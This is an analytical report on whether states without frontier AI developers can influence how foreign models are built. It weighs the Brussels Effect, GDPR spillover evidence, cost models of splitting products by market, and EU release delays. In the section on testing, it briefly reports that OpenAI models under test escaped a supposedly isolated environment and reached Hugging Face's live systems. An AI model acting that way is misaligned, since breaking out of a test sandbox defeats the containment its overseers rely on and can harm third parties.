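# Whether states can govern frontier AI that they do not produce

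## What it means to regulate a technology made elsewhere

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering medical questions, and other companies build products on it. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi. People and firms in most other countries use these models, and many of their governments have begun to write rules for them. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Observers disagree about whether such rules can change how a company in California or Beijing develops a model. The rules may change only the model's documentation or its release date abroad.

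### Where the developers and the computers are

The best model of one year is ordinary a year or two later, so no fixed standard defines a frontier model. Some laws therefore identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

Few countries produce advanced AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, a wider category than frontier models. The research group Epoch AI selects them by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. In 2025, institutions in the United States contributed to 50 of these models, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean ones to 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies produced about 92% of the total, and OpenAI alone produced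 19. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power vary with what researchers count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count, based on the performance of AI chip clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. CNAS estimates that the two countries together account for 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI. On these estimates, all other countries share between 10% and 20%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario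 exercise, assumes about 5% for Europe.

The location of AI computing power doesn't determine who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Many governments would like to stop depending on these companies. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries, plus the EU, backing "sovereign AI" projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. These projects are public investments in domestic computing, models or data. But 40 percent of the countries in the CNAS index back only one project, and a national data centre or a local-language model does not put a country at the frontier.

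### Control of production and control of a market

A producing state has legal authority over a company that trains frontier models. In practice, the only producing states are the United States and China. A non-producing state hosts no frontier developer, though its people and firms use the models. The EU also belongs in this group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws the same division between "producer" and "dependent" states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the second group as governing models built elsewhere by companies these states can neither license nor tax.

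From here on, control of production means a state's authority over the developer, its staff, its computers and its exports. A state with that authority can require a licence before a training run, question the engineers, or send inspectors to a data centre. It can also work through the companies that rent out the computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that these companies largely have the information to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used.

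In June 2026, the United States used its authority over exports and staff to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for one of the models.

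Such authority lets a state override a company's decisions, but the state may not use it for years. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) stresses that private firms still mostly decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to use and when to release it.

Control of a market is a narrower power. It lets a state set conditions for selling a product in its territory, fine sellers, and order products withdrawn. The conditions may cover how the product is made. For example, a state can ban the sale of a model unless its developer tested it in a certain way during training. But the company can respond by no longer selling there, an option it lacks at home.

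### A model from training to use

During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Schwab and colleagues stress that training sets a model's capabilities, which every product built on it inherits. In their example, a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual images of children, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. Frontier models are normally trained under the authority of the producing state.

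Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer measures what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. A non-producing state can take part if the company lets it. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have built public bodies that evaluate models by agreement with developers. Harm can occur during testing, before any sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The models had been running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

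A developer may also use a model internally, for its own programming or research, before selling it or without ever selling it. Foreign regulators have the least reach at this stage because nothing has entered their markets. Even the developer's home country may have little law covering such use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite expert comment that existing AI regulation does not extend to it.

A market regulator first gains firm leverage over a model when the developer releases it, and that leverage depends on the kind of release. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and developers offered 45 of them through an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The developer keeps the weights, and both it and the producing state can cut customers off later. When a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power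 can run a copy. Neither the developer nor its government can recall those copies, so a non-producing state has to deal with whoever runs them.

Customers use AI models largely inside the regulating state, for example when a bank in Frankfurt screens loans or a hospital in Nairobi summarises records. A non-producing state has its ordinary powers over its own firms and public bodies, and most such states have written their rules to govern this use. Schwab and colleagues found almost nothing in their twenty jurisdictions that applies to a model before its release, apart from EU law and South Korea's 2025 AI statute.

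A customer's request may travel to a computer in another country. Vendors now let customers restrict processing to chosen regions, a practice that *Beyond Training* (2026) rates as ready for use. Location settles only part of the legal question, because international law recognises a state's claim over its own nationals and companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. The estimate is rough, since the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. They also caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control, which depends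 on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

### France, Canada and the United Kingdom

France and Canada sit near the boundary between producing and non-producing states. France is home to Mistral AI and Canada to Cohere, and both companies train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still class both countries as hosting no frontier developer, because outside estimates put the companies' training compute below California's threshold of 10^26 operations as of 30 July 2026. France has control of production over Mistral in every sense given above, but it has no company at the frontier. A larger training run could change that, as could a lower threshold. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and places extra duties on it, from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

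Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and works on Google's Gemini models, but it belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research as Google's when it ranks organisations, and Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom in their sample of jurisdictions without a frontier developer. British law binds DeepMind's London offices and staff, but it gives the British government no comparable authority over Alphabet or over exports from the United States. The United Kingdom is therefore best treated as a non-producing state with partial authority over production. A British order to DeepMind's engineers would use that authority, while a condition on the sale of Gemini in Britain would not.

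### Four levels of effect

A rule's effect abroad can be small. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But a mention commits a company to very little, and the article warns against mistaking influence for impact.

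Four levels give a more exact measure. The examples in the table follow one hypothetical rule, under which a state admits a model to its market only if the developer has tested whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks and has dealt with what it found.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliance inside the territory | The company meets the rule for customers in that state | It files a test report and blocks certain requests from users there |
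| 2. Change of the product worldwide | Customers everywhere receive the altered product | It blocks the same requests in every country |
| 3. Change in how models are developed | The company trains, tests or uses models differently before release | It tests during training and halts a run when the results pass a limit |
| 4. Reduction of the risk itself | The harm becomes less likely or less severe | Attackers succeed less often than they would have without the rule |

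A later release date in one territory belongs at the first level. The levels need not come in order. A developer could change its training methods for all its models without changing the risk, if the tests miss the dangerous ability or attackers switch to another company's model.

### The argument that production need not be controlled

Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks that states without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and firms deploy AI models, because they cannot realistically constrain how others build them. The opposite view holds that a state with a sufficiently attractive market can influence how models are built elsewhere. This is the reasoning behind the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies want access to its market. Applied to frontier AI, the argument needs five premises, each of which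 rules out a way for a company to avoid changing how it develops its models.

1. The market is worth more to the company than compliance costs. If it is not, the company can withdraw from the territory or never launch there.
2. One version of the model is cheaper than two. Otherwise the company can offer an altered version in the territory and leave the product as it was everywhere else. The Brussels Times article relies on a related claim, that separate systems of AI governance for different markets may prove too complex and inefficient to run.
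3. The duty reaches development and not only sale. A company can satisfy a rule about labels, manuals or customer notices without touching a training run.
4. The regulator can check what the company tells it. Much of the evidence lies in the developer's own records and on computers in another country, and a company that expects no check can report a change it has not made.
5. The regulator will impose a sanction although the producing state objects. If the company expects its own government to shield it, it can refuse openly and keep selling.

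The first premise and the last two are enough for compliance inside the territory. Changing the product worldwide also requires the second, and changing how it is developed also requires the third. Even if all five hold, risk may not fall, because that also depends on whether the required measures work and on what developers outside the rule's reach do.

Two other routes depend less on the size of one market. A technical standard, such as an agreed method for testing a model, can spread because customers and business partners ask for it, even where no law requires it. Laws and norms can also spread when other states copy them. Each state that adopts the rule adds its own customers, so no single market has to be large enough to influence a developer on its own. Schwab and colleagues make this point about several sizeable economies that align their requirements for AI systems entering their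 markets. Both routes still require someone to check whether the developer did what it claimed.

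## How access to a market can change a product made abroad

Long before AI, companies had to decide whether selling in a market was worth the cost of following its rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described one result in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Companies outside Europe often followed EU rules on chemicals, mergers or privacy, even for customers whom those rules did not protect. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her argument, builds on an older idea called the "California Effect". California has a large market and strict environmental rules, and a manufacturer that must meet them to sell there may find it cheapest to build everything to the same standard. Bradford identified five conditions for a state's rules to spread this way worldwide.

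### Five conditions

To change a product made abroad, a regulator needs a market that companies cannot easily replace. This depends on how a company's sales there compare with its sales at home and in third countries. American car manufacturers sold virtually no cars in the EU, so EU rules on recyclable parts and heavy metals had little effect on them, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers had strong European sales and adjusted. A company also weighs the value of access against the cost of adjustment, which includes the initial redesign and recurring expenses such as licences and approvals.

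A large market gives little leverage if nobody enforces its rules. The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and legal authority to impose sanctions. Bradford considers the power to exclude a company from the market the decisive part of this capacity. In 2014 she thought few jurisdictions besides the EU and the United States had it.

The rules must also be stricter than other states' rules, because a company will follow the strictest standard, which usually satisfies the laxer ones too. A state with the capacity to regulate strictly may choose not to. The United States has capable agencies, but since the 1980s it has mostly preferred lighter consumer and environmental rules than the EU. Following the strictest standard does not work when one state requires what another forbids, because no single version of a product can satisfy both.

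Fourth, the target of the rule must be unable to move away. Shoppers in Lyon stay in Lyon whatever the EU requires of toys, so a toymaker has to meet the rule or lose them. Capital is more mobile, so a tax on financial transactions in the EU could push trading to other financial centres.

These four conditions secure compliance inside the territory. The product changes worldwide only if it is also hard to split by market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The obstacle can be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001. American authorities had cleared the deal, but it fell through everywhere because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when a company cannot isolate the data of its European users, or economic, as when Dow Chemical announced that all its production would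 follow the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods. DVDs, by contrast, are easy to split, because region codes let film distributors vary content and release dates by territory at little cost. A rule in one region therefore need not affect the others. Technology can also make an indivisible product divisible, and a strict rule gives companies a reason to develop that technology.

Bradford distinguishes two ways EU rules spread abroad. In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other states adopt similar rules. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because companies that already bear the cost of the EU rule may lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors. This section is mainly concerned with de facto spread because it doesn't require any other government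 to act.

### Comply, split, leave or defy

In a simple model, these conditions become a company's choice among four options. It can make its product comply with the rule and sell that version everywhere, make a second version for the regulated market, leave that market, or keep selling the old product there and risk punishment.

The figures in this example are invented. A company has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion and earns $4 billion a year in profit from EU customers. Selling one compliant version everywhere costs $0.5 billion a year, including any sales lost outside the EU because customers there preferred the old product. A separate EU version costs $0.8 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion, and *p* is the probability that the regulator detects a breach and imposes that fine.

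| Option | Annual EU profit after costs and expected penalties |
|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $4bn − $0.5bn = $3.5bn |
| Make a second version for the EU | $4bn − $0.8bn = $3.2bn |
| Leave the EU | $0 |
| Defy, with a fine as the only penalty | $4bn − *p* × $1.5bn |
| Defy, with a fine and loss of the market for a year | $4bn − *p* × $5.5bn |

Complying everywhere is more profitable for the company than making a second version or leaving the market. Defying the rules is more profitable still if the expected cost of doing so is below $0.5 billion. A $1.5 billion fine alone therefore deters the company only if the probability of punishment exceeds one third (0.5 divided by 1.5). If the regulator can also close the market for a year, the company would lose its $4 billion profit as well, and the threshold falls to about 9% (0.5 divided by 5.5). Closing the market for three years would lower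 it to under 4%.

These thresholds assume the maximum fine. If the fine were half the maximum, the probability of punishment would have to exceed two thirds to deter the company. A fine below $0.5 billion would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

A larger fine gives the company more reason to comply, but it does not affect the choice between one version and two, because both options comply. Suppose the rule delays every release worldwide and the cost of a single version rises to $1 billion. The company would then prefer to make a second version for $0.8 billion, and only EU customers would receive the altered product. To get a worldwide change, the regulator must rely on the cost of splitting the product or write a duty that covers how the company develops all its versions.

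In the same model, a company that earned $0.4 billion in the EU instead of $4 billion would lose $0.1 billion a year by complying. It would do better to leave than to defy the rules if the probability of a fine exceeded about 27%. A fine tied to worldwide turnover can therefore drive suppliers out of a small market without improving what they sell.

Real companies have more options than these four. They can delay a release until the rule becomes clearer, or comply with the cheap parts of a rule and neglect the expensive ones. The probability of punishment then depends partly on how visible the neglected parts are. The model also leaves out rivals, whose departure would make the market more valuable to the companies that stay, and the company's home government, which may retaliate against the regulator. It leaves out reputation too. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*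 (2021), Bradford noted that some companies could split their product but keep one version to protect a global brand, or to avoid telling some customers that their interests matter less than those of Europeans. If customers elsewhere will pay more for a product that meets EU rules, the cost of keeping a single version falls and may even become a gain.

### Evidence from data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the best-studied test of this reasoning. When it began to apply on 25 May 2018, maximum fines rose from between €12,000 and €600,000 under the earlier national laws to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Just before that date, Google and Facebook announced new privacy terms for users everywhere, and many observers took this as proof of the Brussels Effect.

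*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) examined whether ordinary websites changed too, tracking 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018. It counted the other companies' servers that each homepage contacted as it loaded. Sites contact such servers to show adverts, measure their audience or play videos, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. The study separately counted the servers that responded with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later. It then grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how far each count dropped immediately after the GDPR took effect.

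| Owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Servers contacted | Servers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, non-EU audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU owner, non-EU audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence that the law influenced companies it did not bind, but the drop there was less than a third of that in the first row and did not last. By November 2018, the sites the law did not cover were contacting more outside servers than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had returned to its old level by October, then fell again. In the three groups under the law, the reduction in cookies persisted.

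The cause of the small drop is uncertain. The GDPR took effect for everyone on the same day, so the researchers had no clean control group and compared each group with its own past. The sites in the last row also showed no sign of a European audience, so the expense of running a second version does not readily explain why they changed. Some owners may have changed these sites along with others that did serve Europeans. Other owners may have been unsure whether the law covered them, and Peukert and colleagues describe considerable doubt about this at the time.

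Privacy policies allow a more direct test, because they state which customers receive which rights. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) tracks the policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019, using automated text analysis and manual review of a sample. Many American services rewrote their policies after the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted compliant terms worldwide. Most of those that rewrote their policies to meet the GDPR deliberately withheld at least some of the new protections from Americans. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter described the decisions of Google and Facebook as "outliers."

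Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, law professors at New York University, found nearly the opposite. They compared the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR. According to NYU Law's *Catching Spills* (2024), an interview with the two, 75% of the firms used identical policy language for EU and American residents. Firms extended the cheaper protections more often than the expensive ones, which fits the decision model. But the strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler thinks that European staff and in-house lawyers may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

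The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different samples and measures. A firm can publish one text for everybody that includes a clause granting certain rights only to Europeans, so identical wording is weaker evidence of equal treatment than Frankenreiter's comparison of the rights themselves. Both studies also rely mainly on what companies promise. Davis points out that firms do not comply perfectly even in the EU, and that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

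For most online services, then, access to the European market did not produce a uniform worldwide product. Frontier AI developers, however, resemble the outliers more than the average website, because they are few and very large, and several have European offices. Peukert and colleagues also found that after the GDPR, Google lost fewer contacts than other suppliers of web technology and gained market share. The biggest companies can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more customers, which makes them more likely to stay in a regulated market. But they can also best afford to maintain two versions, so their size does not make them more likely to sell one version everywhere.

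### What the European market is worth to an AI developer

For frontier AI, the first premise depends on how much profit a developer would give up by leaving the EU. Published arguments have mostly relied on broader measures. Engler's 2022 Brookings forecast, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, refers to the EU's 450 million consumers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) argues that the European market for AI products is large and that multinational companies serve much of it. Neither statement measures a frontier developer's European revenue or profit. Older figures may also overstate the EU's relative size. In 2014 Bradford put its economy at about $17 trillion and the American one at just over $15 trillion, but the United Kingdom has since left the EU, and the American economy is now larger.

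Even a developer that loses money overall can have a strong reason to stay in the European market. The profit it would give up by leaving is its European revenue minus the cost of serving European customers, mainly computing, staff and sales. The cost of training a model is not part of this calculation, because the developer pays it whether or not it sells the model in Europe.

The share of sales that must come from Europe to make compliance worthwhile depends on how much compliance costs. In the invented example, suppose the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar of European sales after the cost of serving those customers. Its $4 billion of EU profit then comes from $10 billion of sales, a fifth of its turnover. The company would need only $1.25 billion of European sales, or 2.5% of turnover, to cover a compliance cost of $0.5 billion. If the rule required changes to training that cost $2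 billion a year, it would need $5 billion of European sales, or 10% of turnover. A modest European share is therefore enough to make documentation and test reports worthwhile, but it may not be enough for duties that alter or slow down development.

Whether the target of a rule can move depends on what the rule regulates. If the EU placed conditions on training runs in European data centres, a developer could train elsewhere, as most already do. Conditions on sales to European customers are harder to avoid because customers are much less mobile. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider the inelasticity of demand, meaning how few customers stop buying when compliance raises a product's price or removes some of its functions. They expect demand for some AI products to fall little. If it fell sharply, the European market would shrink and developers would have less reason to comply. A multinational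 bank, for example, might move some of its AI work to an office outside the EU if the European version of a model were clearly worse.

Of the five conditions, the cost of making a second version is the least settled for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung expect it to be high when a developer has to change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. How often a rule would require such a change to a frontier model is a technical question.

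### Two forecasts from 2022

Both forecasts appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while the AI Act was still a proposal. In both, the law would influence some products outside Europe, but the forecasts differed on how many. For high-risk systems, which faced the proposal's strictest requirements short of a ban, the predicted outcome depended on the kind of product.

| Subject | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
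|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Worldwide effect particularly likely for medical devices | Clear effect, though foreign companies, governments and standards bodies would help shape the rules |
| Other high-risk software | Likely for some worker-management and legal tools, less so for credit scoring | Strong for international platforms, weak for software built on local data |
| Telling users that they face an AI system | Modest chance of worldwide adoption | Likely on most websites, less so in apps made for one country |
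| General-purpose models | Effect possible | Not among the three groups of rules examined |

The disagreement over software is mainly about whether a product can be divided by market. Brookings uses the example of LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users and are hard to separate by country. A vendor of recruitment software, however, already builds different models for different employers and languages, so it can apply the EU rules to its European models and save the expense elsewhere. Engler expected such vendors to keep cheap measures such as automatic logs for all their models, and to skip costly ones such as human oversight outside the EU. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler later reported a similar pattern for privacy terms.

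Siegmann and Anderljung were closer to the actual outcome on general-purpose models. They noted that lawmakers might add specific requirements for these models, and the 2024 Act includes them. They also described how EU rules could change a model even if the law placed no duty on it. A developer may build its model to EU requirements so that other companies can easily make compliant products from it. The developer is then responding to its business customers, and its choice depends on how many of them sell in Europe.

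Most of the other predictions are unresolved. Crum (2025) wrote in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that, as of August 2025, it was too early to tell whether the Act was setting a global standard, because much of its implementation was unfinished. Mentions of the Act in company disclosures do not settle the question either.

After Donald Trump's re-election, as Crum recounts, the American government sided openly with its technology companies and opposed EU sanctions against them. Neither forecast's framework covered this kind of pressure. Siegmann and Anderljung list five factors much like Bradford's, and none is the attitude of the company's own government. Brookings expected foreign governments to intervene, but mainly by helping to draft technical standards. The American pressure, together with similar demands from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider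 pausing the Act's implementation. In the decision model, such pressure lowers the probability of punishment without changing the size of the market or the maximum fine. In the invented example, a company that expected the probability to fall from 40% to 20% would stop complying if a fine were the only penalty, but would still comply if it could also lose the market.

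## Whether a frontier model can be made differently for one market

American pressure affects whether a developer expects a penalty in Europe, but a developer that decides to comply still has to choose between making one version of its model and making two. The second premise holds only if one version is cheaper. Whether it is depends on whether the rule covers the training data and weights, the testing and security of the model, the features and filters of the product around it, or the documents that describe it. Training a second set of weights can cost almost as much as training the first, while writing separate documents requires little more than staff time.

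### What a second version costs

Training data and weights are the hardest layer to split by market. What a model learns from its data spreads across billions of weights, so a developer cannot remove one publisher's articles after training as it would delete a file. It has to leave them out before training starts. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, the final text requires developers to exclude websites known for piracy from their training data. A developer that wanted these sites in its American model but not in its European one would have to train two models from the beginning, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking".

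The rule changes less of the data than it could have, because the drafters dropped a proposed duty to check the source of copyrighted data acquired from other companies. Lawyers at William Fry think that without that duty, unlawful content could enter training data unnoticed.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, extended the reasoning about training to much of the Act in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024). It argued that many requirements concern what developers do before or during training, so a company that ignored them outside the EU would have to pay for training twice. It also expected companies to respect copyright opt-outs (notices by which rights holders keep their work out of training data) worldwide. But a duty that applies during training requires a second training run only when it alters the weights. A developer can, for example, record its data sources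 while it trains a model and then give the record only to European authorities.

The cost of a separate European model depends on which part of production a rule affects, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on the main training run, $50 million on the later tuning that teaches the model what to refuse, and $5 million on a filter. A European model with different training data would cost another $1.05 billion, because the developer would have to repeat both the main run and the tuning. Changing only what the model refused would cost $50 million, and a separate filter would cost $5 million. Now suppose that offering the European version everywhere would reduce the developer's profit outside Europe by $20 million. The developer would offer that version everywhere if the rule concerned data or tuning, but would make two versions if it concerned only a filter. The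 result for tuning is the least certain, because a developer can store a small change as an add-on to shared weights, which is cheaper than maintaining a full second model.

Safety tests are different because they examine the model without changing it. Once a developer has tested a set of weights for the ability to attack computer networks, the result is valid in every market, so skipping the test for other markets saves nothing. However, if a European rule requires weeks of testing before release, the developer can launch in the United States first and in the EU when the tests are finished. The Center for AI Policy considered such delays the main reason a company might separate its markets, though it called the incentive "tenuous".

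Security is harder to vary by market. The same weights are stored in data centres on several continents, and a thief needs only one copy, so strong protection for the European copies alone would not protect the model. Incident tracking would be easier to separate, since a company could report only what happens in Europe. The Center thought lower standards elsewhere would save little on either duty, perhaps too little to justify running two processes.

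Features and filters are much cheaper to vary. A filter is usually a separate program that checks a user's request or the model's answer, and the company can turn it on according to where the customer's account is registered. The company can withhold voice, image or memory functions in the same way, without changing the weights. It pays for some engineering and testing, and some users will get around the restrictions by disguising their location.

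Companies can also vary their documents with little effort, but they may still prefer one set. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that must choose between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators can also use. Christoph wants the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to require a standard summary of each evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the evaluation without repeating it. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form and each country designs its own template, Christoph expects the team to prepare five packages. He also notes that countries hoping to build their own AI industry may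 prefer a domestic system even if it costs more.

### Christoph and Iradukunda on the Code of Practice

In a later article, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, Christoph argued that companies can easily split AI compliance by market. As Schwab and colleagues explain his reasoning, firms complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems with which they stored data and obtained consent, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker parallel system for other countries. An AI developer's main expense, by contrast, is the trained model, which it can sell unchanged everywhere. It can give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures, and give others only what their own laws require. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. EU rules could influence those changes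 only if the EU specified them early enough.

Iradukunda reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, a 2025 article for the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety from an African perspective. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the systems companies build from it, and that customising a model for each market is expensive. Companies that sign the Code will therefore follow these measures everywhere, making the Code a global baseline for them.

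Christoph's account of the GDPR is too simple. Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies showed that many firms also split their GDPR compliance by market. This barely weakens Christoph's main point about AI. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* lists documentation, safety evaluations and assessments of systemic risk among the Act's requirements for models. A developer could do all of this without changing the model's weights.

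Iradukunda's first premise covers both examining a model and changing it, but only changing it makes it safer. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks. The developer can retrain the model, in which case customers everywhere will receive the new weights, or put a filter in front of the old weights only in Europe. Both responses address a risk that comes from the model, but only retraining is expensive to confine to one market.

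Iradukunda is therefore right about training data, changes to the weights and most security measures. Christoph is right about documents, and his reasoning also applies to filters and features, which a developer can vary by market without making a second model. Testing falls between the two positions, because the results apply to every market but the developer can still release the model earlier in markets that don't require a test.

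The two authors also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says 5 to 15 companies worldwide produce these models. Christoph's exception for frontier models covers much the same companies. The two authors still disagree about how often these companies will meet a European duty by changing a model's weights.

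A company can also decline to sign the code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that non-signatories are still bound by the Act and may show compliance in other ways. Some could choose methods that are easier to confine to Europe. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in its *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear that September. A company unsure what the law requires has reason to put off an expensive change to the weights.

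### Models and features withheld from Europe

The easiest way for a developer to treat one market differently is to release a product there later, or never. Customers in that market keep the older model, and the developer doesn't have to build anything.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, compared the availability of 375 language models in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom from June 2018 to May 2026. According to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news report based on Euronews coverage, developers delayed or never released at least 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, or 82%. The 68 cases seem to combine both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to about 67.

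Some delays were short, such as the 71 days European users waited for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more obstacles than text models. Still, on these figures, nearly nine in ten models reached the EU without a recorded delay.

GovAI identified data protection as the main regulatory obstacle. The United Kingdom kept a law very similar to the GDPR when it left the EU, but it had fewer delays. The researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower guidance on how the rules apply to training and releasing language models. If that is right, a regulator could shorten some delays by clarifying its rules without relaxing them.

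Four cases involving Meta and Apple show the laws at work. The reasons in the table are the companies' own.

| Product | Held back in the EU | Stated reason | Law concerned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Ireland's data regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts | GDPR | Text-only release in March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly the GDPR | The licence excluded developers based in the EU, as did that of Llama 4 in April 2025 |
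| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Duties to work with rivals' products could weaken privacy and security | Digital Markets Act | Release from 31 March 2025 |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | Extra engineering to meet the same duties while protecting conversations | Digital Markets Act | Release in December 2025 |

The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their products to rivals. It covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple offered its AI features on Macs in the EU from October 2024, months before iPhone users there received them. Apple had little difficulty splitting its product even within the EU according to which devices the law covered.

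None of the four cases resulted from the AI Act, and the Act can explain few of the delays in GovAI's data. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. GovAI's data end in May 2026, so none of the delays they cover can have resulted from a penalty under these powers, though some developers may have held models back as a precaution. GovAI expects the effects of the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act to appear over the coming years.

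Much of what the public hears about delays comes from companies that want lighter rules. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, warned that the Code and the Commission's guidelines could suppress the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe. Meta also had the highest rate of delayed and withheld releases in GovAI's study, at 26% in the EU and 15% in the United Kingdom, so much of the evidence for its warning comes from its own decisions.

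GovAI's count is better evidence than a trade association's survey asking its members whether regulation has slowed them down, because GovAI is a non-profit funded mainly by philanthropic grants and other researchers can check release dates. The causes of delays are harder to establish. A company has a reason to mention only the regulation if it lacks the computing power to launch everywhere at once or is in a dispute with a regulator.

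These delays belong to the first of the four levels because they changed only what Europeans could use and when. In the Meta and Apple cases, customers elsewhere received the product on the original schedule. While Europeans waited, they had some protection if the product was dangerous and lost its benefits if it was useful. The developer had no need to change the model for anyone else.

### Models that anyone can download

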